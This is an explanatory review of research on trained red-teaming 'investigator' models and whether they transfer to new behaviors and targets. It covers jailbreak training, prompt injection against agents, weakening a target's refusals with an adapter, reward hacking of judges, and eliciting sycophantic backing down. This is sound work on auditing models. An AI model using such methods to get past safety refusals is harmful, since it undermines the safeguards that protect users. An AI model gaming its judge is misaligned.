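# Do trained elicitation policies work on new behaviors and new target models?

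## What a trained elicitation policy is and what can transfer

An elicitation policy, or investigator, is a language model trained to write prompts that make a second language model show a described behavior. The behavior can be anything a reader could recognize in a response, such as repeating a popular myth or revealing information the model was trained to withhold. Developers use investigators to look for such faults before releasing a model, a practice they call red teaming. Papers also call the investigator an attacker, a red-team model or a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a system that chooses actions.

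Training an investigator takes many queries to particular models about a particular list of behaviors. Its users often want to test a newer model or look for a behavior that was not on the list. Whether the investigator still works in those cases is a question of transfer, a term that covers several things that studies tend to conflate.

### From prompt to score

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator to make a model repeat common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA question set, such as the belief that matadors wave red capes because the color red angers bulls. The investigator's input, called the behavior description, consisted of the question, its wrong answer and the criterion that the response should support that answer to the question. For the matador example, the investigator asked about the sights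 and sounds that matadors use to provoke a bull. Its question mentioned neither capes nor the color red, and a curious student might have typed it.

The target model, a small Llama model with fixed weights, answered with a list of cues. One was a red and yellow cape whose color and movement, according to the answer, stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. A judge then compared the answer with the behavior description. During training, the judge was the same Llama model in another role, and it output the probability that the answer supports the myth. The policy is trained to raise that probability. At test time, a judge gives a yes or no verdict, and a yes counts as a success.

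A judge can also be an ordinary program. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model abandons a correct answer because the user falsely insists it is wrong. For that behavior, they could reward the investigator by checking the target's reply for a fixed string, such as an admission of a mistake.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, write the whole loop as one objective:

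$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid r),\; y \sim p_M(\cdot \mid x)}\big[S_r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the behavior description, $\pi_\theta$ the investigator with weights $\theta$, $x$ the prompt, $M$ the target, $y$ its response, and $S_r$ the judge's score, which in their work runs from 0 to 100. Training changes only $\theta$, so someone can swap the description, the target or the judge afterward.

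### Why anyone wants a reusable policy

The alternative to a trained investigator is per-instance search, which runs a new optimization for every behavior and every target. Some methods use the target's gradients to adjust the prompt, while others have a second model revise it repeatedly. Li and colleagues describe their approach as moving this computation into training, so that a new behavior needs only a few samples. This is usually called amortized elicitation.

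Suppose, with invented numbers, that training an investigator takes 100,000 queries to the target, after which it needs 10 queries per behavior, while search needs 2,000. The investigator uses fewer queries in total once there are about 51 behaviors to test. If it doesn't transfer to new behaviors, the auditor has to know all 51 before training. If it doesn't transfer to new targets, the auditor has to repeat the training whenever the target changes, and each round of training has fewer uses over which to recover its 100,000 queries.

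Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on a target's responses to general chat prompts and used it for all their tasks, so the queries needed to train it could be spread over many test objectives (they suggest more than a hundred). Their reinforcement-learned policies needed far fewer queries, but each was trained for a single task, so those queries could not be shared between tasks. This limit seems to come from training one policy per task rather than from reinforcement learning itself. An investigator trained on many kinds of behavior description could in principle spread its training queries over many tasks too.

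There are also practical reasons. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, note that preparing a new training sequence for each target is expensive, and that a tester may not know which model an application uses. Fixed test sets don't stay useful for long, because newer models soon pass them. Huang and colleagues argue that these models often still have the fault, but that it now appears on inputs the old tests don't contain.

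*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses "investigator" more broadly, for an agent that chats with a model, analyzes data and uses interpretability tools to uncover a hidden goal. The agent's developers use such agents to help audit frontier models. That kind of investigator has to work out what is wrong with the model, whereas the investigators discussed here start from a description of the behavior and look for a prompt that elicits it.

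### History

The basic arrangement dates from 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot while a classifier marked offensive replies (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*). An untrained generator drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. A version trained with reinforcement learning did so over 40% of the time, although 78% of its questions contained the same word. That generator was trained only to draw offensive replies and could not be asked for a different behavior. The investigator models in Li and colleagues take a description of the behavior as input. Testing a policy on a behavior it has not seen only makes sense if it takes such an input.

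### What can be new at test time

Two of the swappable parts, the behavior and the target, give a grid of four cases.

| | Target used in training | New target |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavior used in training** | No transfer; shows only that training worked | Held-out target |
| **New behavior** | Held-out behavior | Both held out |

An auditor checking a new model for a new behavior is in the bottom right cell, but experiments often test other cells. Burzyński and colleagues randomly split 47 behaviors, training on 8 and testing on the other 39 against the same target, which isolates the effect of changing the behavior.

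Other designs combine old and new tasks in one score. Yin and colleagues study prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent follow it. They trained their investigator on the GitHub tasks of a benchmark called AgentDyn, then tested it on the whole benchmark, including the GitHub tasks, against models not used in its training. The overall percentage therefore averages results on old and new tasks, all against new targets. They also report scores by domain, which separate out the harder case of new tasks on new targets.

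Two further changes often come along with these.

One thing that can change is the task environment, meaning the applications and documents around the prompt. Yin and colleagues also tested their investigators on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark that covers banking, travel, Slack and office work. Each investigator faced the target from the last stage of its own training, so the target stayed the same while the environment changed. The planted tasks presumably changed too, since it is hard to see how a new benchmark could avoid that.

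The other is the judge. An investigator can earn reward with responses that the judge wrongly scores as showing the behavior. This is called reward hacking, and Li and colleagues report some instances of it. If the same judge also scores the test, those responses count as successes there too. For their tests on harmful requests, Li and colleagues trained with a small Llama judge and tested with a grader built on GPT-4, which they concede gives some false positives. Using a new judge for the test is the better design, but a lower score may then mean either that the policy failed or that the new judge is stricter. Burzyński and colleagues, for instance, count a response as a success only when it gets the full 100 points.

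### How new is a new behavior?

"Held out" means only that a behavior was absent from training. It could still be very close to something that was present.

The least novel test case is a new instance of a behavior type seen in training. In a side experiment, Huang and colleagues trained on a single conversation in which a user wrongly disputes an answer, then tested on the full set of 73 such conversations, which involved different disputed facts but the same fault.

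The next case is a new behavior in a trained category. The 47 behaviors of Burzyński and colleagues all come from one collection about hazardous substances, so every test behavior closely resembles some of the 8 training behaviors. A random split of a narrow collection will nearly always produce this similarity.

Transfer to a new category of behavior is a bigger step. Suppose someone asks the matador investigator, which was trained on popular myths, to make a model forget a dietary restriction that the user mentioned earlier in the conversation. Little of what works for eliciting myths would help it write a good prompt for this task. If it succeeds anyway, it has probably learned something general about steering models.

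Some test items don't even reach the mildest grade. For their experiments on harmful requests, Li and colleagues produced 5,000 training examples by showing a language model items from the test set, three at a time for the harmful strings, and asking it to write more like them. The test items may not appear word for word in the training data, but that data was modeled on them. A high score here shows that one investigator can cover many closely related requests, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of requests.

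### What carries over

Studies use "transfer" for carrying either a piece of text or a set of weights from one case to another.

Prompt replay means sending prompts found against one model, unchanged, to another. Li and colleagues took prompts written for a small Llama model and tried them on a larger Llama and on closed models from other companies. Replay can work on a new target model but hardly ever on a new behavior, since a prompt about bullfighting won't elicit a myth about veins.

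Zero-shot policy transfer keeps the investigator's weights fixed and samples new prompts for a new behavior or target model. It can cover new behaviors because the investigator takes the behavior description as input.

Continued training takes the old investigator and trains it further on the new target. The target is then no longer held out, so the result should be compared with an investigator trained on the same target from scratch, to measure whether the earlier training helped. Earlier training can be decisive when there is a cold start, meaning that every early attempt fails and reinforcement learning has no successes to learn from. Yin and colleagues report their zero-shot and continued-training results separately, and the two should be interpreted separately.

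When only the target is new, zero-shot transfer is similar to prompt replay. The investigator of Yin and colleagues gets the same template for every target, and its input doesn't identify the target. Its fresh prompts for an old task therefore come from the same distribution whether the target is old or new. The main difference from replay is that replayed prompts have usually already succeeded on some target, while fresh prompts haven't been filtered for success. An investigator that holds a conversation can adapt to the target without further training. The two-turn policies of Huang and colleagues, for example, write the second message after seeing the target's reply to the first, so they can write different prompts for different targets.

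### Counting successes

Most studies report success@k, the share of test cases in which at least one of $k$ sampled prompts succeeds. Papers write it as ASR@k (for attack success rate) or pass@k. If a single prompt succeeds on test case $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the samples are independent, then over $N$ cases

$$\text{success@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

The choice of $k$ can change which policy looks better. In an invented example, two policies are tested on ten behaviors. Policy A uses one approach, which works 90% of the time on five behaviors and never on the other five. Policy B varies its approach and succeeds 20% of the time on each of the ten.

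| | success@1 | success@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 45% | 50% |
| Policy B | 20% | 89% |

More attempts barely help A because it fails only on behaviors it cannot elicit at all. B suits an auditor who needs one working prompt per behavior, while A suits a tester who gets a single attempt. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal with real models on a related continuous score: an investigator that mostly used one strategy had the better average, while a mixture of several investigators had the better best-of-k. A policy can therefore keep its success@10 on a new target while its success@1 drops substantially, and the two metrics would then support different conclusions about how well it transfers.

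Studies also use different values of $k$ (10 for Yin and colleagues, 25 for Li and colleagues), so their percentages can't be compared directly. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a success@25 of about 22%.

### The untrained investigator as baseline

A raw success rate on a new case is weak evidence of transfer, partly because an investigator starts out as a general-purpose language model, which can already write a plausible prompt from a behavior description. If the new target is weak, or $k$ is large, the model might have done nearly as well without training. The effect of training is the difference in success rate between the trained and untrained investigator on the same cases, with the same instructions, judge and $k$.

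Yin and colleagues run this control on every new target, using the small Qwen model they trained their investigator from. Huang and colleagues run a similar control, giving an untrained Qwen model the same instructions as their trained policies.

The control is weaker when the behavior is harmful, because the starting model is usually safety-trained and may refuse to write the prompts. Burzyński and colleagues found that theirs frequently refused, so in one of their comparison methods they lightly fine-tuned the investigator against refusal before its main training. An untrained score of 0% can therefore mean either that the model lacked the skill or that it refused. If it refused, part of the apparent gain from training comes only from removing refusals, and that change would carry over to any target and any behavior even if the investigator had learned nothing about elicitation. Comparing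 the untouched investigator with one that received only the light fine-tuning would distinguish refusal from lack of skill.

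## What the training objective promises for new cases

Training changes an investigator only through reward, and that reward comes from particular behaviors and targets. How much training should help with other behaviors and targets depends on how the reward is defined. Li and colleagues state their objective in full, so their method is a convenient example.

### Three stages of training

The simplest version of the task is string elicitation. The behavior description is an exact string $y$, and the investigator has to write a prompt $x$ that makes the target $m$ output $y$. Finding such a prompt is hard because there are so many possible prompts, but it is easy to see what string a given prompt produces, since the target responds to any prompt it receives.

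In the first stage, Li and colleagues took prompts from an existing dataset, recorded the target model's response to each, and fine-tuned a second model to predict the prompt from the response. They used a million of these pairs for their experiment on ordinary web text. The fine-tuned model writes prompts on the right topic (given a response about teaching strategies, it writes something about education), but these prompts often fail to make the target produce the given response.

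The second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs with one marked as better. For each string $y$, the investigator writes several prompts, and the better prompt in each pair is the one that makes the target more likely to produce $y$. Training makes the investigator more likely to write the better prompt and less likely to write the other, with a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the investigator. The process then repeats with fresh prompts. After too many repetitions, performance can drop sharply and the investigator can start to write gibberish, probably because its training pairs have become too similar to each other.

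DPO also narrows what the investigator writes. In some runs it ended up mostly asking the target to repeat the string, which works but tells an auditor very little. The third stage, named after the Frank-Wolfe optimization algorithm of 1956, counters this by training further investigators with an adjusted reward:

$$r_i(x,y)=\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda \log \bar\pi_{i-1}(x\mid y)$$

Here $\bar\pi_{i-1}$ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. A prompt they were likely to generate has a high $\log \bar\pi_{i-1}$ and so receives less reward. In the web-text experiment, the first round produced prompts that used repetition, and later rounds produced prompts that supply a table of facts or lead naturally into the string. The final investigator is a mixture of the investigators from all rounds. Its entropy, which measures how varied its prompts are, was 1.43, compared with 0.40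 after DPO alone.

All three stages serve one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big]+\beta_1 H(\pi_\theta)-\beta_2 H(\pi_\theta,p_m)$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the wanted string, over a distribution $P$ of strings and over the prompts that the investigator writes for them. The second rewards entropy. The third is a fluency penalty, $H(\pi_\theta,p_m)=\mathbb{E}[-\log p_m(x)]$, which grows when the target assigns the prompt itself a low probability, as it does with gibberish. The $\lambda$ in the Frank-Wolfe reward equals $\beta_1-\beta_2$. (Anyone reimplementing the method should note that the pseudocode passes $\lambda$ to DPO as its regularization strength where the derivation calls for $\beta_2$. In the web-text experiment these are 0.5 and 0.1.)

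When the behavior is a description instead of a string, the method uses two models. One writes a response that would satisfy the description, and the other writes a prompt to elicit that response. Going from description to prompt in one step did no better than fine-tuning alone. The first model gets its main reward from the judge, and the target affects it only through the fluency penalty and the fine-tuning data. The second model's reward is the probability the target assigns to the response, so changing the target should hurt mainly the second model.

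### The posterior reading

If $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$, the ideal investigator has a simple form. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_m(x\mid y)\propto p_m(y\mid x)\,p_m(x),$$

and this posterior is exactly the distribution that maximizes $\mathcal{L}$. It treats the target's own probability for a piece of text as the prior, then asks which prompts probably came before the response $y$. Li and colleagues accordingly describe their method as amortized posterior inference, meaning that one network learns to approximate the posterior for every $y$ in $P$.

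*PosteriorBench* (2026) poses the closely related problem of drawing probable transcripts from a model's own distribution, given that they show a certain behavior. Such samples would show an auditor how the behavior usually comes about.

The investigators of Li and colleagues are some way from this ideal. For general weights, the maximum of $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\pi^*(x\mid y)\propto\big[p_m(y\mid x)\;p_m(x)^{\beta_2}\big]^{1/\beta_1}.$$

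With the web-text settings, $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.1$, the exponent on whether a prompt works is ten times the exponent on whether it is natural. A success from an investigator trained this way therefore shows that a working prompt exists, but is much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would happen to write it. The DPO step is also approximate, because it uses the latest investigator as the reference model instead of $p_m$, as the theory requires.

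With any of these weights, both the prior and the likelihood depend on the target model, so a different target has a different ideal investigator.

### One target and one distribution of behaviors

Two investigators that write identical prompts for every string in $P$ get the same score under $\mathcal{L}$, even if their prompts for all other strings are completely different. An investigator's prompts for strings outside $P$ depend on its starting model and on how far its training on $P$ generalizes, and the objective controls neither.

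In the jailbreaking experiments, fine-tuning used a broad collection of real conversations, while DPO used a narrower $P$ chosen to match the goal, such as a set of harmful strings. Fine-tuning got the investigator to write on-topic prompts, but nearly all of its reliability came from DPO. On harmful strings, success@25 was 2.6% after fine-tuning and 98.8% after DPO. So for a behavior far from $P$, a cautious guess is that the investigator will perform more like the fine-tuned model than the finished one.

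For a new target $m'$ the effect can be written exactly. Let $R_m$ be the first term of the objective. If the behaviors and the investigator stay the same, then

$$R_{m'}-R_m=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\log p_{m'}(y\mid x)-\log p_m(y\mid x)\big].$$

The average covers only the prompts that the investigator proposes. If two models agree on those prompts, transfer is perfect, even if the models behave very differently in general. Models that are nearly identical in general may still disagree on the proposed prompts.

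Training selects prompts for their success on the original target model $m$. Some of these prompts work for reasons that hold for many models and others because of a quirk of $m$, but the objective rewards both equally. The score is therefore likely to fall on a new model $m'$ even when $m'$ is no more robust than $m$ overall.

An invented example shows how much the entropy term might matter. Prompts of type A work 90% of the time on the training target and 0.2% of the time on a new one, while prompts of type B work 61% of the time on both. An investigator that writes only type A drops from 90% to 0.2% when the target changes. One that writes both types equally often succeeds about 76% of the time on the training target and about 30% of the time on the new one. Li and colleagues added the entropy term to uncover more strategies, but it may also limit the drop in success when the target changes.

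The formula uses log-probabilities, which can exaggerate a loss. Suppose half the prompts always work on $m'$ and the other half have a success probability of $e^{-40}$. The mean log-probability is $-20$, which looks hopeless, but the average success rate is about 50%. Success rates are therefore the better measure of transfer.

When the behaviors change too, from $P$ to some new set $Q$, the total change splits into two parts:

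$$R_{m'}(Q)-R_m(P)=\big[R_{m'}(Q)-R_m(Q)\big]+\big[R_m(Q)-R_m(P)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new target, and the second is the effect of the new behaviors, some of which may be harder for anyone to elicit. An auditor who still has access to the old target can measure $R_m(Q)$ to find out which change reduced performance.

### The amortization gap

Even on the cases it was trained for, a single network that serves all of them may do worse than a solution tailored to each. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this loss in a different setting. A variational autoencoder describes each image by a short code, and an encoder network predicts, for any image $d$, a distribution $q$ over the codes that could have produced it. Training maximizes a lower bound $\mathcal{L}[q]$ on the log-probability of the image. If $q^*$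 is the best distribution of the permitted form for that one image, the shortfall splits in two:

$$\log p(d)-\mathcal{L}[q]=\underbrace{\log p(d)-\mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*]-\mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

The approximation gap is there because the permitted form is too simple. The amortization gap is the price of having one encoder for all images. To find $q^*$, Cremer and colleagues ran a separate optimization for each image. With the simpler of their two forms for $q$, they got these gaps, in nats (units of natural log-probability):

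| Image set | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR, reduced to 3 bits | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap was the larger of the two gaps on the harder image sets. A bigger encoder reduced it to 1.11 on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. All of these images came from the training set, so unfamiliar inputs did not cause the gap.

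For an investigator, the corresponding quantity is the difference between the best prompt distribution for one behavior on one target and the distribution the shared policy produces. Per-instance search is an attempt to find that best distribution. The image results don't establish how large the difference is for prompts, but they are a reason not to assume it is small, especially on hard problems.

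A small gap in training also doesn't guarantee a small gap on new cases. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder that is too flexible can overfit the training set, and that restricting it can improve generalization. An investigator could overfit in the same way by memorizing a good prompt for each training behavior. It would then score very well on $P$ but be of little use outside it.

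The usual way to shrink the gap is to do some extra computation for each case. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes using the network's output as a starting point and then refining it for the case at hand. In elicitation, this would mean starting a search from the investigator's prompts or training the investigator further on the new target. Either option gives up some of the computation that amortization saves. Burzyński and colleagues spent about \$50 training an investigator for one behavior and about \$200 training one jointly on eight behaviors, so the joint run costs half as much as eight separate ones even if it transfers to nothing else.

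### Several targets, or a chance to query the target

Averaging the objective over a set of training targets is one way to make it account for more than one model. The effect of averaging depends on whether the reward is a log-probability or a success rate.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Mean success rate | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 3% |
| Prompt B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

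Averaging success rates across target models can favor a prompt that works very well on some models and almost never on others. Averaging log-probabilities ranks prompts by the geometric mean of their success rates, which favors prompts that work on every model, because one near-certain failure sharply lowers the score. Training on this second average strongly discourages prompts that exploit a single model's quirks, but the objective still includes no models outside the training set. The hope is that a prompt that works on several models does so for a reason that also applies to new ones.

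Joint training may also have a different purpose, which is to give the investigator some reward early on. Yin and colleagues describe an earlier method, RL-Hammer, that trains against a weak and a strong target together for this reason. With a success-rate reward, prompts that beat only the weak target still earn credit.

The other way is to let the investigator query the target before choosing a final prompt. The investigator's prompt $x$ then depends on both the behavior description $y$ and a history $h$ of earlier attempts and replies, so the policy becomes $\pi_\theta(x\mid y,h)$. Such a policy can learn a procedure, such as switching approach after a certain kind of refusal, which can produce different prompts for a new model without any change in the investigator's weights.

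An investigator probably needs to train against several targets to benefit fully from querying. If the target never changes during training, the investigator gains nothing from using the history to work out what kind of model it faces. Li and colleagues tested only single prompts, and suggest investigators that submit multiple prompts and call tools as future work.

### When every attempt fails

So far the reward has been a log-probability, which can distinguish between prompts even when neither would produce the wanted string in practice. If one prompt gives the string a probability of $e^{-50}$ and another $e^{-40}$, DPO can still rank them. Computing this reward requires a specific string and access to the target's probabilities. Yin and colleagues assume neither. Their investigator can only send prompts to the target, and its reward is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise.

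With a reward like that, a common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $K$ prompts for the same case and compares each prompt's reward with the rest of the group. Prompts that beat their group become more likely. If all $K$ succeed or all $K$ fail, there is nothing to compare, and the group contributes no reward signal. When each prompt succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

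$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

| Success probability $s$ | $K=8$ | $K=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | about 100% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47% |

At $s=0.001$ and $K=8$, fewer than one group in a hundred is useful. Larger groups are useful more often but require more queries, and for small $s$ the two effects nearly cancel. At $s=0.001$, the investigator needs about a thousand queries per success whatever the group size. At $s=0$, the cold start, no group size helps. In the last row, the target is so easy that the investigator has little left to learn from it.

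Transfer is therefore also useful as a starting point for further training. If an investigator trained elsewhere succeeds on the new target only 10% of the time, 57% of its groups are useful, compared with under 1% for an investigator that starts at 0.1%. Yin and colleagues therefore freeze the investigator before training on a new target and check that its success rate there is above zero. The check is sensible and takes little compute, but an average above zero doesn't guarantee useful groups. If the investigator always succeeds on 1% of cases and never on the rest, its average is 1% and none of its groups are useful.

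Graded scores don't necessarily solve the problem. Burzyński and colleagues' judge gives no credit for merely avoiding a refusal, so if every response in a group is a refusal or generic talk, they all get the same score, just as they would with a 0 or 1 reward.

### The propensity bound

Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced one remedy in 2025, the propensity bound (PRBO). A Transluce summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes it as a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's responses meet criteria stated in plain language. The method takes responses from a second, more compliant model $q$ and corrects for how unlikely the target would have been to give them. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explains that this gives a smoother reward for very rare behaviors.

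As Burzyński and colleagues restate it, the reward for a prompt $x$ is

$$\widehat R(x,y)=\lambda S(x,y)+\log\frac{p_M(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)},$$

where $y$ is a response sampled from $q$, $M$ is the target, $S$ the judge's score and $\lambda$ a weight (unrelated to the one in Frank-Wolfe). Suppose $q$ gives a fully satisfactory response to each of two prompts. With invented numbers, the first response has a log-probability of $-60$ under the target and $-30$ under $q$, and the second $-40$ and $-32$. If both have the top score of zero on a scale that runs from $-100$ to 0, the rewards are $-30$ and $-8$. Sampling from the target itself would almost certainly have shown two failures. The bound shows that the second prompt is much closer to working.

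It is a lower bound because of Jensen's inequality:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_M}\big[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\lambda S(x,y)+\log\frac{p_M(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

On the same scale, $e^{\lambda S}$ is 1 for a perfect response and almost 0 for a bad one, so the left side is roughly the log of the target's chance of fully showing the behavior. The two sides are equal when $q$ produces responses in proportion to $p_M(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)}$, which is close to the target's own distribution given that the behavior occurs. The goal in *PosteriorBench* is to sample from this kind of posterior. If $q$ produces responses that show the behavior in a style the target would never use, the bound is loose and can rank prompts wrongly.

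Chowdhury and colleagues later added a combined version, which also samples a response $y_p$ from the real target and takes the better of the two rewards:

$$\widehat R_{\text{comb}}(x)=\max\{\widehat R(x,y_q),\;\lambda S(x,y_p)\}-\log 2$$

Early in training, the signal comes from the compliant model, and once real successes appear, it can come from them instead. The $-\log 2$ term corrects for taking the larger of two values.

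The method needs the probability of a whole response under both models, which rules out targets that return only text. The weight $\lambda$ must also be chosen carefully. In a sweep by Burzyński and colleagues on a single behavior, the combined version succeeded at $\lambda=1.1$, very rarely at 1.3, and never at the four other values they tried between 0.9 and 2.5.

PRBO provides no stronger guarantee for new targets than the original objective does, because its correction term is meant to tie the reward back to one particular $M$.

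### The Curriculum of Models

Burzyński and colleagues propose training on real successes, but against easier versions of the target first. They fine-tune an adapter, a small change $\Delta W$ to the target's weights $W_0$, that makes it stop refusing. They can then apply the adapter at any strength $\alpha$:

$$W=W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

At $\alpha=1$ the target rarely refuses. Its refusal rate rises smoothly as $\alpha$ falls to 0, where the target is the original model. Training starts at $\alpha=1$ and lowers it in five equal steps, taking the next step whenever the mean score of the latest group reaches 60 out of 100. In a typical run the reward drops at each step and then recovers. With several behaviors, each has its own $\alpha$, so easy behaviors can reach the original model while hard ones are still at an earlier step.

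The adapter keeps $s$ in the table above away from zero throughout. The reward requires only sampled responses and a judge, not response probabilities, but building the adapter requires the target model's weights.

Every step is also a small transfer problem, since an investigator trained at one strength has to get some successes at the next. With two steps, the last of which went from $\alpha=0.5$ directly to the original model, all three training runs reached the original model and then failed there. Five and ten steps both gave consistently high scores. In the two-step runs, investigators that succeeded at $\alpha=0.5$ made no progress on the original model, even though the two models had the same architecture and differed only by half of a small adapter. These results come from a single behavior on a single target.

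Moving on too early, at a threshold of 20 instead of 60, also caused one run in three to fail before it reached the original model. A threshold of 90 worked but took nearly twice as many training steps.

Training on a set of related behaviors may provide a curriculum without any change to the target. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that learning to elicit the easier behaviors helps the investigator with the harder ones, which would be transfer between behaviors within a single training run. This fits the results of Burzyński and colleagues, in which PRBO mostly failed when trained on one behavior at a time but did well when trained on eight together. In theory, the best policy for one behavior is at least as good on that behavior as any shared policy, but training has to find it, and a shared investigator can get past a cold start that stops one trained on a single behavior.

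## Experiments on hallucinations, aberrant conduct and concealed behaviors

Safety-trained models refuse most plain requests for harmful text, and much of what an investigator learns from reward training in jailbreaking experiments is how to get past these refusals. Refusals don't hide many other faults. For example, developers don't train models to refuse questions about bullfighting, so an investigator looking for false beliefs about bulls starts from a much better position and may gain less from training. Concealed behaviors are hard to elicit because the target may behave normally until a prompt contains the right trigger.

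### False beliefs and psychiatric symptoms

Li and colleagues ran two experiments on behaviors that their target, Llama-3.1 8B, doesn't normally refuse. For the first, they turned the wrong answers in TruthfulQA into 3,600 behavior descriptions like the one about matadors. For the second, they had GPT-4o extract descriptions of symptoms from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and tested on 3,804 of them. One description is of a response suggesting that its subject has intrusive thoughts and tries to suppress them through repetitive actions.

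The table gives success@25 after each stage of training, with their two jailbreaking tasks for comparison.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | After DPO | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Psychiatric symptoms | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Harmful requests | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful strings | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Reward training added 56 percentage points on harmful requests, but only 3.5 on false beliefs and 5.2 on symptoms.

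Success@25 does not capture all of the improvement. Li and colleagues also report the average log-probability that the judge assigns to "yes", which rose from −3.05 to −2.61 for false beliefs and from −1.23 to −0.80 for symptoms. The corresponding geometric mean probabilities rose from about 5% to 7% and from about 29% to 45%. However, training used the same kind of score as its reward, so part of the rise may come from prompts that suit this particular judge.

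Whether these results show transfer to new behaviors depends on the stage of training. In the false-belief experiment, the descriptions for supervised fine-tuning came from UltraChat, a large collection of synthetic conversations, so the investigator had not yet trained on TruthfulQA when it reached 81.7%. For the later stages, DPO and Frank-Wolfe, the appendix gives the number of training rounds and the weights, but no split between training and test descriptions. The 3,600 test cases are the entire TruthfulQA set, so unless Li and colleagues built a second set that they don't mention, these stages trained on the test descriptions. Transfer is even harder to judge in the symptom experiment, because GPT-4o mini wrote the fine-tuning data and Li and colleagues don't report in the appendix how close its descriptions were to those from the manual.

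So the 85.2% and 80.7% aren't evidence of transfer to held-out behaviors. But reward training adds only a few points on what are probably its own training cases, so it is unlikely to add much more on new ones. Little would be lost if that gain didn't carry over, since fine-tuning alone already reaches around 80%.

How much of that 80% comes from fine-tuning is unclear, because Li and colleagues didn't run an untrained model on the same descriptions.

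The definition of success also makes these tasks easier than they sound. In one published example, the investigator had to elicit the false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. It wrote first-person horror fiction, and the target continued the story. The judge only had to decide whether the response supported the claim, which a vampire story does. But continuing a story is not a hallucination in the usual sense, and the same model would probably answer a direct question about vampires sensibly.

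The symptom experiment has the same problem, but worse. Several of the published prompts ask the target to rewrite a passage in the voice of a person with the condition, and the target complies. A convincing monologue for a hoarder demonstrates writing ability. Li and colleagues motivate the experiment with Sydney, the chatbot that showed an unhealthy attachment to a journalist, but performing a symptom on request is weak evidence of that kind of conduct. Descriptions that ruled out both fiction and impersonation on request would make a much better test. They would probably also lower the starting point and leave more room for improvement from reward training.

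Li and colleagues raised the false-belief rate to 93% by pooling 25 prompts from each of three Frank-Wolfe rounds. They think this shows that different strategies work for different myths. That may be right, but pooling also triples the number of attempts, and they give no figure for 75 prompts from the fine-tuned model alone.

### Faults that appear over a conversation

Huang and colleagues used stricter tests, with an untrained control. Two of their tasks don't involve harmful requests. In one, the investigator tries to make the target back down from a correct answer. In the other, the user has mentioned a preference, such as a dislike of brown furniture, and the investigator looks for a follow-up message that makes the target ignore that preference.

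On five target models, they compared fixed test cases from published benchmarks, the untrained Qwen model, the model fine-tuned on general chat, and reinforcement-learned policies that write one message or two. These are the averages over the five targets:

| Source of the prompts | Backing down (73 cases) | Ignoring a preference (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Published test cases | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Untrained model | 1.9% | 7.7% |
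| Fine-tuned on general chat | 10.4% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% |

(Huang and colleagues give 45% and 19% as their headline results for reinforcement learning. The 45% takes whichever of the two policies did better on each target.)

Training clearly helps elicit backing down. The published cases produced no failures in three of the five targets, while the trained policies succeeded 18% to 58% of the time, depending on the target. Because backing down involves no refusal, this large gain shows that the small gains in the false-belief experiment aren't typical of every behavior outside jailbreaking.

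The results on the preference task are less favorable to training than the paper's summary suggests. The old test cases had a higher average success rate than either trained policy. They elicited the behavior from the three smallest targets 35% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% to 25% for the two-message policy. The trained policies did better only on the two larger Qwen models, with 11% to 16% against 5%. With 20 conversations, 5% is a single conversation, so none of these differences is very reliable.

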